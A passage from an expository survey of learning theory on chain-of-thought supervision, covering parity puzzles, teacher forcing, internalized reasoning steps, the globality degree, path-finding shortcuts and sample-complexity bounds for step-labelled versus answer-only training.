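Their network uses the same tree, with bits written as $+1$ and $-1$ so that the parity of a pair is its product. To produce the result at position $m$, it takes a weighted average of the earlier values and applies a fixed function $\varphi$:

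$$\hat{x}_m = \varphi\Big(\sum_{j<m} \sigma_{j,m}\, x_j\Big), \qquad \varphi(0) = -1, \quad \varphi(\pm 1) = 1.$$

The weights $\sigma_{j,m}$, known as attention, are positive and add up to 1. Suppose they are 1/2 on each of the two correct positions and 0 elsewhere. Then the output is the product of the two values. If the values agree, their average is $+1$ or $-1$ and $\varphi$ returns $+1$. If they differ, their average is 0 and $\varphi$ returns $-1$. Kim and Suzuki build $\varphi$ into the network, so training only has to find the right positions.

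With teacher forcing, a single update is enough to learn parity. At the start, every earlier position has the same weight, and the gradient contains averages, over the training examples, of the correct result multiplied by two earlier values. For the correct pair this product is always $+1$, so its average is 1. For any other pair it is $+1$ about half the time and $-1$ otherwise, so with 10,000 examples the average is typically around 0.01. One very large update therefore raises the weights on the correct positions for every step of the tree at once and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. The theorem requires slightly more than $d^2$ examples and a large enough $d$.

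Kim and Suzuki also proved a lower bound for answer-only labels when the gradient is an average over a finite dataset. The bound is exponential only if the dataset is exponentially large. With about $d^{13}$ examples, and gradients as inaccurate as the one-update theorem allows, it only rules out success in fewer than about $\sqrt{d}$ updates. The bound depends on dataset size because two parities that are uncorrelated over all inputs have a chance correlation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on a sample of $n$ examples. A smaller dataset can therefore give gradient descent more signal.

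### Training without a teacher

Kim and Suzuki also studied training without teacher forcing. The steps are still labelled, since the loss compares every result with the correct one, but the network now takes its own earlier results as input during training. An untrained step averages many random bits and gets a value near 0. The function $\varphi$ maps this value to $-1$ whatever the input, so later steps receive a constant and can't learn anything from it.

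The network computes each level of the tree in one step, so with 32 counting switches, errors pass through 5 levels instead of 31 successive steps. Rounding the weights to whole numbers after each update removes small errors.

The most interesting addition is a consistency check, which runs the network on extra random inputs without labels. If a result is close to $-1$ on all of them, it can't be a real parity, and a filter sets everything above it in the tree to zero. The bottom level therefore learns first, without interference from the useless levels above it. Once its results start to vary, the filter stops zeroing the next level. After $\log_2 k$ updates, where $k$ is the number of switches that affect the answer, the whole tree is correct. The check is crude because it detects results that never vary but would miss a wrong parity.

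The tests of these versions used 64 switches, 100,000 examples and ordinary small updates. With 32 counting switches, the network trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately. Teacher forcing solved the puzzle, and so did the consistency check, with one visible drop in the loss for each level. A network trained with step labels but without either aid made fewer errors on the steps at first, then became unstable, and its final answers never beat chance. In this setup, training on correct step labels was not enough unless the network also had reliable earlier results to build on.

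### One new switch at a time

A running parity is another useful decomposition besides the tree. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) use one in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, taking in one counting switch per step. In the eight-switch example, the counting switches read 0, 1, 1, 1, so the running parity is 0, 1, 0, 1. Each result depends on the previous result and one input bit, which is what they mean by sparse dependence.

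This makes the search even simpler, because once the previous result is known, the next one either equals the new switch or is its opposite. The new switch is therefore perfectly correlated with the next result, and every other switch is uncorrelated with it. During training, the model first learns this correlation, then concentrates its attention on that switch, and finally learns to combine it with the previous result. Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer Transformer reaches perfect accuracy this way from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of switches, $n$. The trained model places almost all of its attention at each step on the one relevant switch.

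For answer-only labels, they prove that stochastic gradient descent needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $k$. Their proof relies on limits on memory, because arguments about averages do not cover stochastic gradient descent. A learner that goes through its data only a few times and can store less than about $nk$ bits cannot retain enough about the examples to work out the subset. The network can represent the solution, so the obstacle is learning it. But the theorem applies only to small networks, so it does not cover the Transformers that Wies and colleagues trained. Those have more than 80 million weights, while $nk$ is 32,768 for 256 switches of which 128 count.

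In experiments with a standard architecture and 100 switches, training on answers alone failed within the limit on examples once four or more switches counted. Training with step labels succeeded even when all 100 counted, and the number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to $k$.

Networks can sometimes learn the puzzle from answers alone if they train on the same examples repeatedly. With 20 switches, 6 of which count, most of the networks did so within 1,000 passes through the same 10,000 examples. Networks trained with step labels needed 5 passes. A larger network learned from 50,000 repeated examples but failed with 1,000,000. This fits Kim and Suzuki's point that small datasets contain chance correlations that gradient descent can use, although the experiment does not show that this was the cause.

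Wen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Qwen2-7B, an open language model. Its attention was more concentrated when school mathematics problems were followed by worked solutions than when they were followed by bare answers. Attention was even more concentrated in a version with further mathematical training. Sparse dependence would predict this, but comparing different texts cannot show that sparsity makes worked solutions easier to learn from.

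### Removing the steps after training

All the networks described so far that train on step labels have to write out their steps at test time. Two proofs from 2026 show that a network can learn from labelled steps and then answer without writing them out.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, use the tree and a Transformer with one layer per level. They train the first layer while all the steps are visible, then replace the bottom level of results with zeros. The first layer already computes those results internally, so the second layer can train on them. The process repeats up the tree, with one update per level on a fresh batch of slightly more than $n^2$ examples. The trained network goes from the input to the answer in a single pass. In an experiment with 30 switches of which 16 count, a four-layer network reached 100% accuracy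 this way. Its design helped considerably by fixing in advance which layer handled which level of the tree, so training only had to find the members of each pair.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, prove a similar result for the running parity and a one-layer network. Their network adds up the switches it has selected, and a fixed function turns even totals into 0 and odd totals into 1. They first train on the full chain, then delete its steps one at a time from the front. With the first step gone, the network must compute the running parity of the first two counting switches directly from the input. It has already selected the first switch, so it only has to find the second. Each later deletion requires it to find one more. After $k$ phases the network gives the right answer on every input, and the total running time is polynomial.

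Once trained, the network takes the switches as input and outputs the answer, just as a network trained only on answer labels would. It needed the step labels only during training, to find the right weights.

Without noise, Gaussian elimination could have found the subset from the answers alone, so Tsilivis and colleagues ran another experiment in which they flipped 10% of the final answers but left the steps correct. With 25 switches, of which 12 count, a small network failed when they trained it directly on the answers. It succeeded when they gave it the steps as extra inputs and gradually removed them. Training on a mixture of examples with different numbers of steps also worked, without any schedule for removing them. A computer could still test all 5,200,300 subsets at this size, so the experiment illustrates the advantage of steps, but not on a problem large enough to make noisy parity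 infeasible.

Networks that had learned to work without writing out their steps were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on counters, which keep a running total and restart from zero when it reaches a fixed number. Transformers that wrote out every intermediate total did well on both ordinary inputs and inputs with unusually skewed totals. When they no longer wrote the steps, many still did well on ordinary inputs, but far fewer did well on the skewed ones. The parity theorem rules out such failures because its network has the odd-or-even function built in. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the Transformers lost accuracy because they had to learn the corresponding function themselves.

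## Which intermediate steps help and which do not

The guarantee that Wies and colleagues proved for step labels is useful only if each step depends on just a few earlier values, as in the tree of pairs. The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In the eight-switch puzzle, the correct steps for the input 10111001 were "odd, even, odd", with the answer last. If the teacher writes the same results with the answer first, as "odd, odd, even", the network has to predict the answer from the switches alone, as it would with answer-only labels. It can then get the last result without using the switches, because the answer and the first pair determine it.

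### How many tokens a step must combine

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, turned this idea into a measure called the globality degree. Roughly, it is the number of input tokens that a learner must look at together to find out anything useful about the target. The learner also gets the overall count of each token for free. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set of positions $S$ for which

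$$I(X[S], \hat{P}_X;\, Y) \ge n^{-O(1)}.$$

Here $X[S]$ denotes the tokens at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ the token counts, $Y$ the target and $n$ the input length. The mutual information $I$ is zero when the tokens and counts are independent of the target. The right-hand side is one divided by some polynomial in $n$, which is large enough to detect with a polynomial number of examples.

If parity depends on $k$ switches, and $k$ is at most half of the total, its globality is $k$. For example, if 128 of 256 switches count, the globality is 128. If the scratchpad (the intermediate text) records the running parity, each result depends on only the previous result and one switch, so the globality falls to 2. The globality of a whole scratchpad is the highest globality of any step, given everything before it. A single hard step therefore keeps it high, as when the scratchpad gives the answer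 first.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary Transformer with random starting weights can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as the input grows. They support this with a task in which the model receives the edges of a graph with $2n$ vertices, two of them marked, and must decide whether the marked vertices are connected. The graph is either a single cycle or two cycles of length $n$ with a marked vertex in each. Any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least $n$. Training time grew roughly exponentially with $n$, and a Transformer with 10 million parameters could not learn the task within 100,000 updates once $n$ reached 7.

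Less carefully designed graphs can hide this difficulty. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a Transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 updates, but it seems to have relied on shortcuts such as how many edges each vertex had.

The proof covers only the negative half of the conjecture, for a variant of the cycle task and for full gradient descent with limited precision. The parity of all $n$ bits seems to conflict with the positive half. Token counts determine this parity, so its globality is as low as possible, yet standard training fails on it in practice. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that the loss landscape for Transformers is very steep on this task, and describes the general claim about globality as still a conjecture. Low globality therefore looks more like a necessary condition for learning than a sufficient one.

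Writing more text does not remove the barrier by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their negative theorem to models that can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens but get no labels for them. With labels, the model can learn to solve the cycle task by starting at one marked vertex, writing down each vertex as it follows the cycle, and stopping when it reaches the other marked vertex or returns to the start. This scratchpad has a globality of 3, and a Transformer learned it easily as $n$ grew.

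### Steps that work on longer problems

A scratchpad can make a task learnable but leave the model unable to solve longer versions of it. Abbe and colleagues trained a model on graphs with 24 vertices where the search always took 6 steps, then tested it on graphs of the same size that needed 12. The model handled the 6-step searches perfectly but failed on the 12-step ones because it had also learned how long a search usually lasts.

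The proposed remedy is an inductive scratchpad, which hides all but the latest step. The model sees only the question and the current state and writes the next state, so it has to learn a single rule that it can repeat any number of times. With this scratchpad, the model did generalise to the longer searches.

The same method worked for arithmetic. Models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on additions of up to 10 digits could handle 18. Another version generalized from 4 digits to 26, but it needed a less natural input format padded with random tokens. The method only suits tasks, such as computing a running parity, where the current state and the question contain everything needed for the next step.

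### Fewer but harder steps

Labelled steps are expensive, so we want to know how few are enough. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) introduced length complexity to measure this. For a given class of next-token predictors and a set of target functions, the length complexity $T$ is the smallest number of generated tokens that is enough to compute every target, including the last token, which is the answer. A richer class can do more in each step, so it needs fewer steps.

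Malach's main example uses simple predictors that add up their inputs with fixed weights and output 1 if the total passes a threshold. These can compute any parity of $n$ bits with about $\log n$ tokens by writing the number of counting switches that are on in binary. In the eight-switch example, the counting switches are 0, 1, 1, 1. The count is less than 4, so the first digit is 0. It is at least 2, so the second digit is 1, and subtracting 2 leaves 1, so the third digit is also 1. The result is 011, or three, and its last digit is the parity. With 128 counting switches, this method takes 8 digits, compared with 127 results in the tree.

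Each of these digits can depend on all 128 counting switches, which violates the condition in Wies and colleagues' theorem. The digits are still learnable because each is a threshold on a weighted sum, one of the few kinds of function that standard algorithms can fit efficiently regardless of the number of inputs. So a step that depends on many values can still be learnable if the learner can find the relevant inputs without testing whole combinations of them.

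Parity steps do require testing combinations. Malach shows that if each step takes the parity of up to $r$ earlier values, the number of steps falls by a factor of about $r$, but the computation grows exponentially with $r$ for learners that rely on averages. For 256 switches of which 128 count, the trade-off looks like this:

| Values combined per step | Results per example | Candidate sets for a bottom-level step |
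|---|---|---|
| 2 | 127 | 32,640 |
| 4 | 43 | 174,792,640 |
| 8 | 19 | about 410 trillion |

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates how this affects the amount of data a simplified one-layer Transformer needs. For the training signal to stand out from the noise, a step that combines $r$ values needs on the order of $m^{2(r-1)}$ examples, where $m$ is the number of tokens the model reads. That is $m^2$ for pairs, in line with Kim and Suzuki's result. Leaving out one level of the tree turns pairs into groups of four, which raises the requirement to $m^6$.

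Wies and colleagues left open whether a constant number of labelled steps could help as much as the roughly $d/2$ in their tree. The trade-off above implies that a constant number cannot if the labels are parities of counting switches, at least for learners that rely on averages. For example, with 128 counting switches and four labels per example, including the answer, some step must combine at least 32 values, and there are far too many sets of 32 to search.

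A different kind of label can reveal much more, such as an extra bit for each example that is 1 if more than half of the switches that count are on. When 128 switches count, each of them matches this bit about 53.5% of the time, while every other switch matches it 50% of the time. Tens of thousands of examples would be enough to identify the whole subset, and a program could then compute the parity directly. But the extra bit may not be enough for a neural network, which would still have to learn to compute the parity of those switches. That can be hard even when the subset is fixed and known.

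### When the answer comes before its reasons

Text often puts a decision before the facts that justify it, as the answer-first version of parity does. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a small task to show what can go wrong. A graph has a start node in the middle and several separate arms leading out from it. The model gets a shuffled list of the edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the start to the goal.

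The only real decision is which arm to take. The easy way to choose is to trace the edges back from the goal to the start, since only one edge leads into each node. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it has to trace the whole arm before it writes its first move.

Teacher forcing removes the incentive to learn this. During training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict each later node by following the one edge out of the node before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later nodes. Only the first move still requires tracing the arm, and for that move the training data gives the final answer without any intermediate steps.

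They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The results for GPT-2 Large, a pre-trained language model, were typical of the standard method:

| Arms | Nodes per path | Standard training | First move only | Reversed path | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 50.4% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
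| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

Standard training did about as well as picking an arm at random. Training on the first move alone gave nearly the same accuracy, so labels for the rest of the path made no real difference. To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan forced the model to begin with a random arm. On all but the 20-arm graphs, it then followed that arm to the end almost every time, wherever the goal was.

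Writing the path backwards, from the goal to the start, solved the task. The labels are the same nodes in reverse order, so each node follows from the one before it by a single lookup. This is also why the failure doesn't contradict Wies and colleagues' theorem, which requires the steps to come before the answer that depends on them.

The teacherless method keeps the original order but replaces the revealed answer with dummy tokens during training, so the model can't copy from it. GPT-2 Large then learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the start, although the method doesn't prescribe that order. But the method failed on the largest graphs. Of the two models trained from scratch, one learned only the smallest graph and the other learned none.

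Later methods also make the model predict further ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a simplified two-layer Transformer that predicts several future tokens at once. On a tiny graph with two arms, it learns to attend to the goal first and then follow the edges backwards. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that predicted four tokens at once failed on larger graphs with five arms of length five, while one that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear reached perfect accuracy.

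### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects harder tasks, such as planning the twist in a story before writing its beginning, but they did not test this. Frydenlund (2025) argues in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that their conclusion is much too broad. He trained small Transformers from scratch and confirmed that the original task is unlearnable even on graphs with nine nodes. But he also found several small changes that make it learnable while keeping teacher forcing.

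One change that helps is to pick the goal from anywhere along the arm during training, not only from its end. A goal close to the start requires tracing only an edge or two, so the model sees easy versions of the problem as well as hard ones. Mixing graphs with arms of different lengths helps for the same reason. The model can still use the cheat in both cases, so the cheat cannot be the only cause of the failure. Frydenlund attributes the failure to the lack of simpler versions of the tracing problem in the original task for the model to learn from.

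He also trained models to write out each arm's first node with its matching end node before giving the path. This removes the choice of arm, because the model has to trace all of them. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify the first nodes and the end nodes but couldn't connect them, so the hard part seems to be following a chain of edges internally rather than planning. These scratchpads contain intermediate results, but the model still has to trace a whole arm in a single step to produce each one.

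Frydenlund's results refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot learn this task at all, but they don't show that it learns such tasks efficiently, because none of the methods worked well on larger graphs. The experiments on both sides fit the view that a label helps when it lets the model learn a small piece of the computation it will need later.

### Wrong steps and mixed styles

Human-written solutions contain mistakes, but random mistakes in the steps need not prevent learning. Kim and Suzuki's network finds the right pair of inputs because the product of those two values and the correct result is always $+1$. If 10% of the step labels are wrong at random, this product averages 0.8 at the bottom of the tree and about 0.51 higher up, where the two earlier results can also be wrong. The average for wrong pairs stays near zero, so the right pair is still easy to identify. Their theorem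 doesn't cover noisy labels, but the argument should tolerate a good deal of noise. With answer-only labels, the same error rate makes Gaussian elimination fail.

Steps can also cause trouble when they are all correct. For parity, one teacher might use the tree of pairs while another keeps a running parity. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies datasets that mix solutions from several sources that agree on every answer but take different steps. It uses threshold predictors like Malach's, which a learner can fit efficiently from any one source's solutions.

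Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning from just two sources can become infeasible for any polynomial-time algorithm, even if every solution is labeled with its source. This happens when each source covers a different part of the inputs and the boundary between the parts is hard to learn. A learner can fit one predictor to each source, but it cannot tell which predictor to use on a new question. The problem becomes easy again if the learner may give one answer from each predictor and is scored only on the best one.

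This is a worst-case result, and real collections may have boundaries that are easier to learn. But mixing is common. MathInstruct, a collection of mathematical training data, combines 13 sets of solutions, some written as explanations and others as computer programs. Joshi and colleagues also prove that a small set of solutions in one consistent style can be more useful than a much larger unsorted mixture. If the learner can instead choose which solutions to request from each source as it goes along, it needs only a fixed number from each, regardless of the accuracy required.

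## How many training examples the steps save

Step labels save few examples on parity, because a small number of answers already determines the subset. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model in which they can save many more, and four papers from 2026 worked out most of the remaining details.

### One function, applied many times

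The model is a stripped-down language model. An unknown function $f$ reads a string of tokens and outputs one more. The new token joins the string, $f$ reads the longer string, and so on until it has written $T$ tokens:

$$y_1 = f(x), \quad y_2 = f(x\,y_1), \quad \ldots, \quad y_T = f(x\,y_1 \cdots y_{T-1}).$$

The last token is the answer. The learner sees $x$ and $y_T$ with answer-only labels, and $x$ and all $T$ tokens with step labels. In both cases, it knows a class of functions that contains $f$, the data contain no mistakes, and it must predict $y_T$ for new inputs from the same source. Tokens are 0 or 1 in most of the results.

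The same $f$ generates every token, just as a language model uses the same weights throughout. In Malach's model, by contrast, each step can have its own function, so there are $T$ functions to learn, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $T$ even with step labels.

As with parity, the number of examples needed to learn a class of $N$ functions depends on $\log N$. About $\log N/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, with either kind of label and for any $T$. But many classes are infinite, or so large that the bound is useless.

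The VC dimension is a finer measure of a class's size. It is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. From here on, $d$ stands for the VC dimension, not the number of switches. For example, $d = 2$ if some pair of inputs can receive all four combinations of 0 and 1, but no three inputs can receive all eight. Learning to predict a single token takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples, plus $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ to keep the probability of failure below $\delta$.

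For $T$ tokens, Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples is at most on the order of

$$\frac{dT}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ with answer-only labels}, \qquad \frac{d \log T}{\varepsilon} \ \text{ with step labels},$$

leaving out a factor of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the term for $\delta$. Both proofs count the different ways in which the class can behave on the training data. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ strings in at most $(en/d)^d$ ways, and the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that count. With step labels, $m$ examples contain $mT$ strings whose next token the learner knows, so $T$ enters only through a logarithm. With answers alone, the intermediate tokens are unknown, and each input could lead through about $2^T$ different strings. The logarithm of the count then grows like $dT$.

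The linear growth is sometimes unavoidable. For every $d$ and $T$, Joshi and colleagues constructed a class for which any learner with fewer than $dT/2$ answer-only examples can have an 80% chance of an error of at least 25%.

### What a single answer reveals

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) illustrates the difference with a simple class of functions. Each function has its own hidden, infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far matches the start of that sequence, the function outputs the next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0. The class has VC dimension 1, because a string can be labeled 1 only if it matches the start of the hidden sequence, which determines the labels of all shorter strings.

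Suppose the learner knows that the hidden sequence starts with $T$ zeros and that the bits after those are random. Each input is a string of 1 to $T$ zeros. The answer for an input of $i$ zeros is bit $i + T$ of the sequence, so the $T$ inputs have $T$ unrelated answers. A learner trained only on answers has to see nearly all the inputs, because it can only guess the answers to the rest. With $T = 1{,}000$ and all inputs equally common, it needs about 3,900 random examples to reduce its expected error to 1%.

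The step labels for an input of $i$ zeros are bits $i + 1$ to $i + T$. These include the answers to all shorter inputs, so one worked solution to a long input gives the answers to almost all inputs. About 50 random worked solutions are enough to reach the same 1% error.

The answers are easier to learn when fewer positions in the hidden sequence can hold a 1. If 1s can occur only at the perfect squares, or at a shifted copy of them, then any stretch of $T$ positions contains at most $\sqrt{T}$ places where a 1 is possible, and the VC dimension of the answers drops from $T$ to about $\sqrt{T}$. Hanneke and colleagues used this idea to show that nearly every growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some class. The rate $r$ only has to be non-decreasing and satisfy $r(T_1 + T_2) \le r(T_1) + r(T_2)$, which allows $\log T$, $\sqrt{T}$ and most other familiar rates.

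So the VC dimension of $f$'s class does not determine how many answers a learner needs. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no single number can both separate the classes with slower-than-linear growth from the rest and give a slower-than-linear bound on that growth.

### Taking the length out of the bound

With step labels, Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on $T$ entirely. Their learner splits each worked solution into $T$ one-token examples, trains a small number of predictors, each on a few of the original solutions, and combines their outputs by a vote. A few solutions are therefore enough to reconstruct the combined predictor, and a predictor with such a short description cannot fit a large training set by luck.

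The newer bound has an extra factor, the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class after functions and inputs swap roles. For many natural classes it is about as large as $d$, but it can be exponentially larger. In that case the older bound, with its factor of $\log T$, is better for any realistic $T$.

The result requires a finite VC dimension, and some such condition is necessary. Hanneke and colleagues describe a class with infinite VC dimension whose answers can be learned without any examples when $T$ is even, but cannot be learned even from step labels when $T$ is odd.

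In *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) removed $T$ by a different argument. In their version, an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time, and the learner tries to make as few mistakes as possible. The Littlestone dimension $L$ of a class is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case when predicting single tokens.

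When the learner predicts a whole chain incorrectly, every token before the first wrong one is correct. The learner has therefore made a one-token mistake on the beginning of a correct chain, and the step labels provide the right next token. It can make at most $L$ such mistakes, however long the chains are. A standard conversion turns this into a bound of about $L/\varepsilon$ random examples.

The weakness of this bound is that $L$ can be infinite even when $d = 1$, as it is for the class of functions that output 1 when a real number exceeds some threshold. Joshi and colleagues had shown that if $L$ is finite, the number of examples needed to learn from answers also grows at most like $L \log T$. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that some classes need that many.

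In July 2026, Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found the best possible rate with step labels. For binary tokens it is on the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

even if the learner must get every token in the chain right. This is the same as the rate for predicting one token, so no learner can improve on it in general. A learner that must write a thousand tokens without a single mistake needs at most a constant factor more examples than one that writes a single token.

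Li's learner is too slow to be practical, though. For every new question, it builds a graph of all the chains that functions in the class could produce on the training questions and the new question together. It then assigns a direction to each edge and uses the directed graph to make its prediction.

### Why a majority vote helps

A more natural learner picks any function in the class that reproduces all the training solutions. Joshi and colleagues bounded the number of examples this learner needs, and Li showed that the factor of $\log T$ in their bound is sometimes necessary if the learner picks at random among those functions.

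A small version of Li's counterexample shows the problem. There are 1,024 items, each with its own 10-bit code. An input is a list of items, which the model has to label one after another. The true function labels every item 0. The class also contains 1,024 wrong functions, each of which labels a different item 1 and all the others 0. There are ten input lists, one for each bit of the code, and each contains the 512 items for which that bit is 1. A worked solution to one list rules out the wrong functions that label an item on that list 1, which are half of those remaining.

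After the learner has seen five of the ten lists, 32 rivals remain along with the true function. On any unseen list, 16 of these 33 candidates make a mistake, so a random choice among them fails 48% of the time. The learner has to see nearly all the lists, and the number of lists grows with the logarithm of their length. Li's full construction uses $d$ groups of items and makes the lists rare, so the learner needs on the order of $d \log T/\varepsilon$ examples.

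But on any single item, at most one of the 33 candidates is wrong, so taking the majority answer for each item makes the whole list correct.

In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) showed in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* that voting works for every class. Bagging is an old technique that draws random samples from the training data, with repeats allowed, and trains one model on each sample. In this version, each model must reproduce every step in its own sample. To answer a new question, the models vote on the first token, add the winner to the string, vote on the second, and so on. The method needs about $\log_2(2T/\delta)$ models, which is 18 for $T = 1{,}000$ and a 1% probability of failure.

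The proof uses the hardest step of each question, the step where a randomly trained model is most likely to be wrong. Every model gets that step right in its own training examples, so learning it is an ordinary one-token problem, and how often the models fail at it doesn't depend on $T$. If most models are right at the hardest step, then most are right at each of the other steps too, although different models may be wrong at different steps. A single model has to be right at all $T$ steps, which is a stronger requirement and can raise the number of training examples needed by a factor of $\log T$.

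For binary tokens this matches Li's optimal rate, and for larger vocabularies it is within a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The method assumes that the learner can find a function that fits all the steps, which may be hard for some classes. The proof also gives a constant above 87,000, whereas $\log T$ is only about 7 for a chain of 1,000 tokens. The theorem establishes how the number of examples scales, but it is not evidence that 18 models would beat one on a dataset of ordinary size.

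Running 18 models also takes 18 times as much computation as running one. Altabaa and colleagues prove that a single model can replace the group. The group generates solutions to roughly $n \log(nT)$ new questions, where $n$ is the size of the original training set, and the single model trains on those solutions. It keeps the optimal rate without any further labels from the teacher.

### The saving in numbers

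Take a class with $d = 100$, chains of $T = 1{,}000$ binary tokens and a target error of 0.01. Leaving out constants and the term for $\delta$, the bounds give:

| Labels | Rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, optimal learner | $d/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 |
| Steps, any consistent function | $d \log T/\varepsilon$ | 69,000 |
| Answers, a class with $\sqrt{T}$ growth | $d\sqrt{T}/\varepsilon$ | 316,000 |
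| Answers, the hardest classes | $dT/\varepsilon$ | 10,000,000 |

In the hardest classes, one worked solution therefore replaces 1,000 answers. It also contains 1,000 labelled tokens, so the 10,000 solutions contain as many labels as the 10 million answers and would cost the same if a teacher charged by the token. For a class with $\sqrt{T}$ growth, the solutions would cost more than 30 times as much as the answers. Providing the steps reduces the number of questions needed, which is useful if questions are scarce or if a teacher who has worked out an answer can write down the steps with little extra effort.

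If a guarantee has to hold for every source of inputs, including sources where informative inputs are rare, the steps cannot reduce the number of training examples by much more than a factor of $T$. This is because an answer contains at most one bit of information about $f$, and a chain of $T$ binary tokens contains at most $T$ bits. For a particular function and a particular source, the steps can save more than a factor of $T$, or nothing.

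### How well the steps expose a wrong hypothesis

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, worked out what determines the saving in a particular case. A learner has to rule out wrong hypotheses. An example labeled only with the answer rules out a hypothesis only if it gets that answer wrong, while a single wrong step is enough if the example also labels the steps.

For a hypothesis $h$ and the true function $h_\star$, they define

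$$I(h) = -\log \Pr_x\big[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same steps and the same answer on } x\big].$$

The probability that $h$ survives $m$ random examples is exactly $e^{-m I(h)}$. The CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$, written $I(\varepsilon)$, is the smallest value of $I(h)$ among the hypotheses that get more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers wrong. It describes the bad hypothesis that is hardest to expose. In a class of $N$ hypotheses,

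$$\frac{\log N + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

worked solutions are enough to rule out all the bad ones. The corresponding bound for answers has $\varepsilon$ in place of $I(\varepsilon)$, so one worked solution is worth about $I(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ answers.

Suppose a hypothesis gets only 1% of answers wrong, but its steps differ from those in the worked solutions on half of all inputs. The chance that it fits all of ten examples is about 90% if they show only the answers, and about one in a thousand if they are worked solutions.

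$I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the steps cannot hurt as long as the class contains the true function. They add almost nothing when a bad hypothesis can produce the correct steps and get only the answer wrong. This happens if the steps are unrelated to the rule for the answer, as with a standard introduction that precedes every solution. It also happens when a hypothesis computes a running parity with only the last switch wrong, since every step before the answer is then correct. $I(\varepsilon)$ is infinite if each solution spells out the whole function, because one example is then enough to identify it.

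Altabaa and colleagues tested the measure on finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states according to a fixed table. The answer was whether the machine ended in a particular state, and the steps were the states it passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the CoT information predicted that one worked solution would be as useful as about 600 answers alone. In simulations where the learner picked a random automaton that fitted the data, the actual gain was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. The gain increased with the length of the strings, since a longer run passes through more of the table. Showing only the early states gave most of the benefit.

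A 600-fold gain from ten steps is well above the factor of $T$ in the worst-case guarantees. In this case the inputs were uniformly random and the steps were informative on nearly all of them, so the learner did not have to wait for a rare input.

If the hypothesis class does not contain the true function, step labels can do harm. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that can match all the answers but can never reproduce the steps, perhaps because the teacher uses a method the model cannot imitate. Every hypothesis then has the same error on whole solutions, so minimising that error does not favour hypotheses that give correct answers. Training on the answers alone would work. Human-written solutions could easily create a milder form of this problem.

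### When the saving is mostly in computation

Joshi and colleagues also studied iterated linear thresholds, a class for which the steps save some examples and much more computation. These are threshold predictors like Malach's, but with the same weights at every step. Each one outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the last $d$ tokens, plus a constant $b$, is at least zero. The class has VC dimension about $d$.

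With $d = 3$, weights of 1, 0 and $-1$, $b = 0$ and the input 011, the first total is $0 - 1 = -1$, so the function outputs 0. The last three tokens are now 110, which gives a total of 1, so it outputs 1. The last three tokens are then 101, which gives a total of 0, so it outputs another 1.

With step labels, each of these tokens gives the learner one inequality for the unknown weights:

$$w_2 + w_3 + b < 0, \qquad w_1 + w_2 + b \ge 0, \qquad w_1 + w_3 + b \ge 0.$$

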